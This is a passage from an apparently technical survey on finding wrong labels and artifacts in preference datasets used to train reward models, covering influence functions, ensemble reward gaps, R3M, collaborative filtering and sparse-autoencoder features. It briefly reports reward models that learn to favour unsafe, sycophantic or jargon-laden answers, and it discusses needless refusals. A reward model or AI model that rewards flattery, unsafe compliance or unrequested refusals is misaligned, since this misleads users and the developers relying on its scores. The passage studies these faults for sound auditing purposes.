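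The different faults in the two studies' data explain much of the contrast with Min and colleagues. A request for help with identity theft looks like other harmful requests, so a similarity search will find it, whereas a reversed label leaves the text unchanged. The similarity search also started from a known harmful answer and looked for similar examples, while the outlier scores used sound data as the reference for finding dissimilar ones. An auditor who already has one example of a fault that shows in the text should probably try the similarity search first, since it needs no gradients.

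Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence functions failed: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning stops before the model has converged, and a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. All three could affect reward models too. A reward model's loss is linked more directly to its output than a chat model's is, which may help, but no study has directly compared the two.

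Reviewers of flagged pairs also need to know whether a high score points to the fault itself. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked this by training small language models with and without sentences showing a particular grammatical pattern or stating a particular fact. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, warn that scores computed from single test examples can favour similar wording over similar meaning. They replace the test example with a direction inside the model that represents a concept. For preference data, averaging over many varied validation pairs may reduce this problem.

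### Does influence find only what the validation set targets?

The obvious objection to Min and colleagues' result is that they built the validation set around the fault they had planted, and one of their own experiments supports it. When they replaced the concise validation pairs with pairs whose chosen response was longer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, which means the detector now ranked most of the reversed pairs among the most helpful in the dataset. An auditor who didn't know about the length bias could have concluded that those pairs were good data.

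This happens because the validation set enters the formula only through the sum $g$, so the scores from a mixed set are the sum of the scores from its parts, and opposite preferences about length partly cancel. Influence could still detect the planted bias with the two kinds of pair combined, though less well than with the concise pairs alone. The score may miss a fault entirely if nothing in the validation set is relevant to it. For example, the pharmacy would have little chance of discovering that its reward model favours the slogan "Stay healthy!" if its validation set were 50 pairs about drug interactions, none of which contained the slogan.

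But the auditor doesn't have to name the fault in advance. Each validation pair contributes to $g$ in proportion to $1-p_j$, so a pair the model gets wrong with a gap of −3 counts 20 times as much as one it gets right with a gap of 3. If pharmacists label a random sample of answers and some of the worse ones end in the slogan, the model's mistakes on those pairs will dominate the sum. The influence scores then point to the training pairs that caused the mistakes, even if nobody has noticed the slogan.

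A simulation by Min and colleagues fits this argument. In it, an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently when they compared HelpSteer2 responses. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218, and about 73% of Bob's labels matched what Alice would have chosen. The researchers used Alice's pairs as the validation set, without selecting them for any particular mistake, and adjusted Bob's weights to fit the training pairs that influence functions scored as helpful. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. It fell when the same adjustment was based on Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances. The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob would score every response identically on all four criteria and differ only in how they weigh them, so real disagreements would be harder to repair.

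The validation set can be small, which also weakens the objection. In the tests with planted reversals, performance levelled off at about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. A developer could build several sets of that size, each to test for a different suspected problem, plus one random sample labelled by experts.

The pairs have to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took 145 concise pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF, the AUC for length fell to 0.620, about the same as the AUC for the model's own confidence. The number of pairs can't be the reason, since 50 from HH-RLHF were enough. The pharmacy would therefore need to pay its own experts to label its own customers' questions, even if a public dataset offers thousands of similar pairs for free.

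## Finding wrong labels through reward-model disagreement

Influence functions need carefully labelled validation pairs, whereas the reward gap needs only a trained reward model. The auditor reads the pairs with the most negative gaps first. In the test with planted reversals, this kind of detector barely beat the outlier scores, but it relied on a single model that had already trained on every wrong label four times. Other researchers have tried to make the gap more reliable.

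### Averaging the gap over ten models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same pairs in a different order. If $d_{i,m}$ is the gap that model $m$ assigns to pair $i$, the mean and spread over $M$ models are

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_{i,m},\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i)^2}$$

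They use the gap to measure preference strength. The sign of the mean gap shows whether the models agree with the label on average, and the size of the mean shows how strongly. The spread shows how much the gap depends on training order. If training order makes one model's gap vary by 0.5, the average of ten varies by only about 0.16.

Three of their examples show the range:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Mean gap | Spread |
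|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The first label is almost certainly wrong. In the second pair, neither response is better, and all ten models score them about equally, so the spread is small. A large spread is therefore a poor sign of ambiguity. Across HH-RLHF, the spread was lowest for pairs in the middle of the ranking and rose towards both ends. It is more useful for judging whether the sign of the mean is reliable. A mean of −5.86 is almost eight standard deviations from zero, but with a mean of −0.2 and a spread of 0.5, an auditor who trained only one model could easily have got a positive value.

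About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean gap, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. To check the gaps, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation set by mean gap and had GPT-4 relabel it. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the 500 nearest zero, and 16.4% in the 500 with the lowest.

### What the lowest-scoring pairs do to a reward model

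They then divided the training set into tenths by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six did clearly better. The highest tenth did not produce the best model, apparently because a model can fit such easy pairs by learning superficial patterns. When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, a model trained on those pairs did about as well as one trained on ordinary pairs.

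Annotators who made no mistakes could also produce this result, so it doesn't prove that a fifth of the labels are wrong. Even if every pair had a true gap of 0.8, these annotators would still choose the lower-scoring response 31% of the time. Sorting by gap puts those cases at the bottom, and a model trained only on them learns the opposite of the general preference. Reversing their labels would then make them look like excellent data. The experiment shows that the labels with the lowest gaps contradict the main pattern in the dataset, but not that the annotators would take them back.

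Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the published version of this work, also tried a milder correction called label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the predicted probability $p$ of the chosen response towards 1. Smoothing pushes it towards a target $t$, with the loss

$$-\,t\log p-(1-t)\log(1-p)$$

A target of 0 reverses the label. One version sets $t=\sigma(\hat\mu_i)$, which gives 0.003 for the study advice, 0.5007 for the running routine and 0.9999 for the home address. This almost reverses the first label and trains the new model to score the two running replies almost equally. The new model is effectively trained to match the average of the ten earlier models, so it will also reproduce any artifact they share.

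With ordinary training on the full dataset, the reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell, including on validation labels that GPT-4 had cleaned. Reversing the lowest 10% of labels, or smoothing all of them, kept accuracy stable. The researchers also trained language models against the resulting reward models and had GPT-4-turbo compare each with a model trained by ordinary RLHF, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. The language model from the reversed-label method won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on the harmful prompts, and won 20 and lost 20 on the requests for help.

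That contrast may come from HH-RLHF's two sets of instructions. A worker in the helpfulness half could correctly choose a useful but risky answer, and a reward model that has also learned harmlessness might give that label a negative gap. Reversing the label would make the final model safer without correcting a mistake.

### A correction term for each pair

Instead of changing labels after training, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, estimate the errors during it. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the reward gap $\Delta_i$ of each pair and learns the corrections together with the reward model $r$:

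$$\min_{r,\,\delta}\;\sum_i\Big[-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\Big]$$

A positive correction makes a surprising label less surprising, but each unit of correction costs $\lambda$. This kind of cost, called an $\ell_1$ penalty, sets most corrections to exactly zero. For a fixed reward model the best correction has a simple formula:

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big)-\Delta_i,\;0\Big\}$$

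With $\lambda=0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so R3M corrects exactly the pairs with negative gaps. If the pharmacy's ibuprofen pair has its label reversed and a gap of −0.8, the correction is 0.8, which reduces the push in the wrong direction from 0.69 to 0.5. For a gap of −3, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.5. No corrected pair can push harder than $\lambda$, however negative its gap. With $\lambda=0.7$, R3M corrects only gaps below −0.85.

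Ranking pairs by their corrections is therefore the same as ranking them by the reward gap, with a cut-off. R3M helps an auditor because the wrong labels have less effect on the model that produces the gaps.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the rewards plus the average squared error in the corrections. With $s$ wrong labels, $n$ pairs and $K$ possible combinations of prompt and response, the bound is a constant times $(s+K)/n$. It shrinks to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 wrong labels among 10,000 pairs and 1,000 among a million would fit this condition, but a steady error rate of 1% would not. The corrections must also stay below a fixed size. And because the proof gives every combination its own score, $n$ has to be much larger than $K$, which means comparing the same responses many times. (They say the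 result extends to scores that are a weighted sum of features, which would ease this last requirement.)

The theorem guarantees that rare wrong labels do little damage to the estimated rewards. It does not show that R3M can identify which pairs are wrong, although the R3M paper describes it that way. When wrong labels are rare, setting every correction to zero also gives a small average error. In fact, the theorem fixes the penalty at a value equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above, where the logarithm is minus infinity and no pair gets a correction.

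The experiments support the claim that R3M improves training. R3M beat the standard method on three simulated robot tasks, each tested with three kinds of labelling error. A version for DPO also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation, with Anthropic's Claude 3 as the judge.

### Two models that filter each other's data

A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep the pairs that agree with its existing mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, call this confirmation bias and try to reduce it by training two models together. In each batch, each model discards 20% or 30% of the pairs, keeping those on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. They also sort the data from large gaps to small ones at the start of each epoch, so that both models learn the easy pairs first.

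The table gives the accuracy of models trained on HH-RLHF after the researchers randomly reversed some labels. RewardBench is a public benchmark for reward models.

| Labels reversed | HH-RLHF test, ordinary | HH-RLHF test, collaborative | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 74.4% |

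The gain on RewardBench is about 10 points in every row. It is largest with the original labels, so removing planted errors can't explain it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF already contains many unreliable pairs, though starting with easy pairs might also help for other reasons. The results for Skywork, a more carefully curated dataset, fit the intended explanation better. Its gain on RewardBench was 2.3 points with the original labels and 9.4 with 20% of them reversed.

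The exchange between models seems to matter. With 40% of labels reversed, a single model that filtered its own batches scored 67.6% on RewardBench, the worst of the four versions compared. Pairing models from different families helped slightly. A 3-billion-parameter Llama paired with a Qwen of the same size scored 78.8%, compared with 77.6% for two Llamas and 77.2% for two Qwens.

### Leaving items out of the match

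*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* drops the rule that optimal transport must move all the data. Its method, called SelectiveRM, works on single responses with ratings instead of pairs, and matches each rating $r_i$ to one of the model's predictions $\hat r_j$ at a cost of

$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a text embedding and $\ell$ is the loss. A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the rating. The method matches a fraction $\kappa$ of the data as cheaply as possible and ignores the rest.

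Suppose two of three almost identical warnings about ibuprofen are rated good and the third is rated bad, and the model gives each a 90% chance of being good. The loss is 0.11 for matching a good rating and 2.30 for matching the bad one. With $\kappa=2/3$, the plan with the lowest total loss leaves out the bad rating, so the model doesn't train on it.

In the main test, the researchers reduced the ratings to good or bad and then flipped a fifth of them. SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 existing methods for noisy labels reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so SelectiveRM's advantage over them is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, leaving items out reduced the error to 0.062 even without the text embeddings.

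The method works best when $\kappa$ is close to the share of sound labels, so the developer needs to estimate the noise rate first.

### How many labels in HH-RLHF are wrong?

The same paper puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 38.97%. Other ways of measuring disagreement give quite different figures:

| Figure for HH-RLHF | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 39% | Items that the program Cleanlab flags |
| 37% | Comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed |
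| 25% | Training pairs with a negative gap averaged over ten models |
| 13% and 33% | Labels that human reviewers rejected in two random samples of 100 |

Cleanlab flags an item when a classifier's predictions contradict the item's label. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items, and 321,600 is twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF's training set. This suggests that the researchers treated each response as a separate item, labelled good if it was chosen and bad if it was rejected. But a good response can be rejected in favour of a better one, and its label will then look wrong when the classifier scores it alone.

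The estimates for the other datasets support this explanation. They are 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, and in all three the label rates the response itself. For SHP, where the label is also a comparison, the estimate is 47.8%, about what one would expect if one could tell almost nothing from a single response about whether it won.

The human check is the most direct of the four, but it is small. The 13% from one sample is far below Cleanlab's estimate, while the 33% from the other is not clearly different from that estimate, given the sampling error.

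A reward model can also disagree with many more labels than are wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and a reward model picks the better response 75% of the time, regardless of the label. It disagrees with three quarters of the wrong labels (7.5% of the dataset) and a quarter of the right ones (another 22.5%). In total, it disagrees with 30% of the labels, and only a quarter of those are wrong.

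### Errors, close calls, hard items and minority views

Disputed labels that are not errors have several causes. At the pharmacy, two answers about missed doses might be equally good, so the annotator's choice is nearly random. Or an experienced pharmacist might choose a short, correct answer over a fluent one that overlooks a rare drug interaction. That interaction seldom appears in the training data, so the reward model scores the fluent answer higher and the gap is strongly negative. The pharmacist's label is right and may be one of the most useful in the dataset, and reversing it would train the model to favor the dangerous answer. Finally, a minority of customers want every side effect listed, and their labels will have negative gaps as long as they remain a minority.

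The size of the gap, ignoring its sign, helps identify only the close calls. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for fewer than 40% of pairs and agreed with less than half of the original labels. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half of pairs and agreed with 83% of the labels.

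Annotators can also record how sure they are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had them say whether a response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. A label of "slightly better" with a gap of −0.2 leaves little to investigate, but "much better" with a gap of −3 is worth reviewing because either the annotator or the reward model has made a serious mistake.

Someone has to label the pairs again to separate the remaining cases. An annotator who misclicked will change the label. Other pharmacists will confirm the label for the rare interaction, though a random crowdworker might not. The customers who like long lists will choose the same answer again, while other customers will choose differently. An auditor can see this difference only if the dataset records who labelled each pair.

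### Which pairs to keep

Two lines of work from 2025 seem to give opposite advice about the reward gap. Lin and colleagues favour pairs with large, consistent gaps. An ordinary label implies that the chosen response is certain to win, while the Bradley-Terry model gives it a probability $p$. The label is a fair approximation when $p$ is 0.95 but greatly overstates the preference when $p$ is 0.55. They therefore rank pairs by the absolute value of the gap and drop those with the smallest gaps.

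The derivation assumes that $p$ is at least 0.5, meaning that the reward model agrees with the label. Taking the absolute value of the gap ignores this condition. A gap of −5.86 ranks as high as one of +5.86, so the filter would keep the study advice pair with its wrong label. In general, it removes pairs with small gaps and keeps the pairs where the reward model most confidently disagrees with the label.

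Filtering still helped on one measure. Language models trained with reward models from the filtered data had higher win rates against HH-RLHF's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as judge. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the win rate from 80% to 90% for Llama-2-7B, and keeping half raised it from 64% to 75% for Mistral-7B. These are the best results from several filter sizes, which somewhat overstates the benefit, but the best random subsets reached only 80% and 69%. Filtering hardly changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs. It did raise their "calibrated accuracy", the accuracy implied by the size of their own score gaps, which means they became more confident.

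*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* keeps pairs from the opposite end of the ranking. It scores each response by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more likely preference training has made that response. The researchers used two externally trained models, computed the gap between the two responses' scores in each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They rank by signed value, so the most negative gaps come first, but their argument for choosing small gaps assumes that none are negative.

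They compared this with a random 10% and with SDPO, an earlier method that favours large margins. The figures are RewardBench accuracies.

| Training data | Lowest gaps, 10% | SDPO, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

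The examples with the lowest gaps beat a random sample on every dataset, but beat the full dataset only on SHP. They did better when used to train language models directly with DPO, where the selected 10% usually beat the full data. Selecting them helps get more from a small training budget, which is a different goal from cleaning a dataset. SDPO also beat random selection on all four datasets, so neither end of the range is simply bad data.

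These results are harder to reconcile with the finding that a model trained on the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF does worse than guessing. The difficulty method beat random selection on HH-RLHF too, reaching 70.5% compared with 68.0% for a random 10%. The most likely explanation is that the pairs were scored by different kinds of models. Wang and colleagues used models trained on the same dataset, so their lowest gaps mark labels that contradict its main pattern. With an outside model, the lowest gaps mark labels that contradict that model, but those labels can still be consistent with each other. Length also plays a part, since the score is summed over every word. Choosing the longest 10% of Skywork pairs gave 73.0%, a gain over random selection more than a quarter as large as the method's.

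One result does suggest that errors are concentrated at the very bottom. A model trained on the lowest 5% of SHP reached only 62.8% accuracy, nearly 8 points below one trained on the lowest 10%. Some of that drop may come from having half as much data.

### When the judge has learned the same faults

A reward model can reveal wrong labels only if it hasn't learned to reproduce them. Random mistakes are much easier to find this way than systematic ones, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the random mistakes. Suppose the pharmacy has 100 similar pairs in which the short answer is better, but hurried annotators chose the long one in 70. A model that fits these labels well predicts the long answer with probability 0.7, so the 70 wrong labels have a gap of +0.85 and the 30 right ones a gap of −0.85. An auditor who reversed every label with a negative gap would make all 100 labels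 wrong.

Training ten models doesn't solve this problem, because all ten learn from the same 70 labels. They would disagree little, which would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The two models in collaborative training can cancel each other's chance errors, but because they also share the same data, both will fit the 70 wrong labels easily and pass them on. Splitting the dataset in half doesn't help either, since both halves contain the preference for length.

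An independent reward model, or a committee of public ones, avoids the dataset's own faults but introduces others. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several preference datasets with an independent reward model, which often scored the rejected response above the chosen one in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The paper treats such pairs as potentially misaligned. But if the model favours long answers and the annotators did not, the annotators' labels may be more reliable than the model's scores where the two disagree.

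People therefore have to check some of the disputed labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the noise rate. An auditor could learn more from the same effort by dividing the pairs into bands by reward gap and reading perhaps 50 from each, without seeing the original labels. If 35 of the 50 in the lowest band are wrong, reversing every label in that band would correct more labels than it spoils, but if only 15 are wrong, it would spoil more than it corrects. Reading every pair in the band would be better than reversing them all. The sample has to include pairs with large positive gaps, because these include the wrong labels that the reward model has learned to reproduce.

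## Artifacts from annotators and from how responses were generated

Relabelling a sample of pairs won't reveal most artifacts, because every label affected by an artifact can be correct. Outlier scores don't help either, because they flag rare examples and artifacts are common. For example, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown-style formatting, such as headings and bold text, distinguishes the two responses in 45% of LMArena comparisons and raises a response's win rate by 19 percentage points. An outlier score would be more likely to flag the pairs without this difference in formatting.

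Counting works well for an artifact that someone already suspects. Suppose "Stay healthy!" appears only in the chosen response in 40% of the pharmacy's pairs and only in the rejected response in 10%. When only one response contains the slogan, that response is chosen 80% of the time. An auditor who never thought to count the slogan would miss this pattern, so the auditor needs a way to list how the responses differ before testing which differences predict the label.

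### From embedding differences to readable features

Movva and colleagues begin with the embedding difference $e_A-e_B$, leaving out the label. It has 1,536 coordinates, and a person can't read much from any of them. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to approximate each difference as a sum of a few parts:

$$e_A-e_B\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction the network learns from the whole dataset, and $z_j$ measures how far a particular pair differs along it. On average, only four of the 32 values may be non-zero for a pair, on the assumption that two responses usually differ in a handful of ways. A positive $z_j$ means response A has more of the feature, and a negative one means B does. For the pharmacy's ibuprofen pair, the values might be +1.8 for a feature about warnings, −0.6 for one about a reassuring tone, and zero for most others.

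The second step describes each feature in words. A language model, GPT-5, reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes their responses. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. For each description, a smaller model then marks which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the best description for each feature, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

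On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, only 4.9 passed. The test is not very demanding, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33. A description can therefore pass while leaving out much of what activates the feature. Movva and colleagues advise treating descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

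The third step brings in the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates the probability that A wins:

$$\Pr(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and both $z_j$ and $\ell$ are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If $\beta_j=0.5$, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, which raises a 50% chance of winning to about 62%.

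The regression controls for length because many features tend to appear in longer answers. If answers with bullet points win only because they are longer, $\beta_j$ will be close to zero. The control also keeps length itself off the list of artifacts, so an auditor has to check it separately. The regression finds correlations, so a feature may predict the choice without having influenced the annotator. This hardly matters for an audit, because a reward model can learn the pattern either way.

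### Differences a dataset can measure

The first two steps don't use the labels. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, for example whether any of its pairs compare a religious reply with a secular one. Coverage distances can indicate that something is missing, but a list of features names the differences that are present.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the method of generating responses matters. Both gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation guided by their values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models. Its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question, because some of those models will discuss abortion and others decline. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values. These answers are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they mention social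 justice or recommend luxury over budget options.

On many subjects, a developer would therefore learn little from PRISM's pairs about which values people want an assistant to express, however carefully the annotators chose. Community Alignment would be of little use for learning when people accept a refusal. Developers can find both problems before paying for any labels.

### Preferences the annotators expressed

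The third step shows which measurable differences predict the choice. The table lists some of the effects Movva and colleagues report, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses Markdown-style formatting | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
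| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The change is the difference in A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. An effect of −31 points means that, at equal length, a response wins about 34% of the time when only it refuses and about 65% when only the other response refuses.

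Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the sustainability result and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. The instruction to write answers with diverse values probably produced this unrequested environmental advice. Political preference is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. The annotators were right to reject those answers, but a reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, even in answers to people who asked about it.

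The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty has a similar problem. Annotators may reasonably prefer an answer to a deflection, but a reward model can fit the same labels by penalising every admission of doubt. Bai and colleagues' reward models failed in this way on the human-written comparisons described earlier.

Some preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Annotators in HH-RLHF tend to prefer refusals of unethical requests, while LMArena's visitors vote against such refusals. Developers often pool such datasets, and the reward model must then fit contradictory labels with no information about which audience each came from.

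### How much the features explain

A logistic regression using only these features predicted the labels with a mean AUC of 0.672 across the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. AUC measures how well the predictions rank the pairs that A won above those that B won. Predictions from the full embedding difference were only slightly better than those from the features, so most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from information missing from the embedding.

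The features probably don't capture whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. This is a serious limit for the pharmacy, because the features could reveal that annotators like bullet points but probably not that they overlook wrong doses.

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response, so the features could be checked directly against their explanations. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model rated 60% of these explanations as matching at least one of the pair's active features. The rate was 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so the matching was fairly lenient, but the difference is large.

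*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) offers an alternative without the embeddings and treats the problem as compression. A language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain the choices, such as "prefer the more concise answer". The method groups similar proposals and looks for a short list from which a language model can reconstruct as many of the original labels as possible. The number of labels reconstructed serves as a built-in test of the list. The paper tests the method on synthetic data with known principles and on real preferences from Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

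Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each. When they tested each method's features together in a regression that controlled for length, 43 of their 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as that a response should answer the question with specifics, and none captured LMArena's preference for unsafe answers. The overall result favours Movva and colleagues' own method, but on PKU-SafeRLHF, with both lists in one regression, eight principles were significant and only four features were, so an auditor could reasonably run both.

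### Reversing the votes against refusals

Because each pair has a value for each feature, an auditor can find the pairs that contain a given artifact. Movva and colleagues did this for the refusal feature in LMArena. They checked that pairs with large values usually paired a correct refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe answer, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the most extreme pairs, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data.

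On RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, the reward model trained on the original votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions right, which means it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 votes raised this to 46.2%. Scores on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. The LMArena data came from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering, so fairly few labels made a large difference.

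The researchers chose the direction of this correction based on their values, since the visitors would probably vote the same way again. Most developers would agree with Movva and colleagues about toxic requests, but the same procedure could push a reward model towards any preference its developer holds. The benchmark can't show whether the correction was right, because it is designed to count the safe answer as correct.

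It also matters which responses the feature covers. If some of the 1,000 refusals were of harmless requests, reversing those votes would train the reward model to score needless refusals highly. The pharmacy would want to read a sample of the refusals before reversing any votes, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss overdoses might not help a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

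### Testing one artifact at a time

A feature may predict which response people choose only because it accompanies something they value. For example, responses with lists might win because better-organised writers use lists. To isolate each feature's effect, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same response that differ mainly in that feature. It studied five biases: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

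For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote one response to each of 100 questions to add more of the bias. Rewriting also changes other things, since GPT-4o may tidy up the prose. GPT-4o therefore rewrote each biased version again to remove the bias, so that both versions being compared had been through GPT-4o. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

They then calculated each reward model's skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the biased version higher. They also calculated its miscalibration, which is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. If people prefer the jargon in 30 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in 70, they disagree on at least 40 pairs. They can also disagree often when those rates are similar. Reward models preferred the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of the pairs.

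Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five biases and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. When little else differed between responses, the presence of a bias had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly disliked these features and the models tended to choose responses that had them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, 54.4%. A reward model could learn from these imbalances to score lists and jargon highly even when they don't improve the response.

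But the size of the imbalance doesn't predict how miscalibrated the reward models are. Lists had a larger imbalance than jargon but the lowest miscalibration of all five biases, because people also preferred the version with the list when nothing else differed. Jargon was close to even in the training data, yet the models' preferences about it differed from people's more than half the time. An auditor who ranked artifacts by how unevenly they appear in chosen and rejected responses would have put these two in the wrong order. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances. That is plausible, but they didn't train a reward model on a rebalanced dataset from the start, which would test this directly.

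They did try to correct the finished models. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The change in miscalibration varied a lot:

| Bias | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
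| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List structure | +4.7 |

Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The two increases came from overcorrection. The models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, and training on the new pairs reduced both preferences. Whether this is damage depends on the developer's goal. A developer may want a reward model that scores flattery lower than the public would, but that is again a value judgment, and majority opinion can't be the standard for it.

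Before adding counterexamples, a developer should find out which response people prefer when the two differ only in the feature. A hundred such rewritten pairs, with three judgments each, are enough for a rough answer. The same pairs could serve as validation data for influence functions, which have been used this way to find length-biased labels.

### The pairs a reward model has to memorise

Artifacts also show up in the exceptions to them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's prediction for a pair depends on having seen that pair in training. They trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 copies and absent for the other five. The memorisation score is

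$$\mathbb E\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb E\big[P(y_w\succ y_l)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the models give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.85 when trained on the pair and 0.30 when trained without it, the score is 0.55. Models trained on only the rest of the dataset rate the other response higher, so a model gets this pair right only by memorising it.

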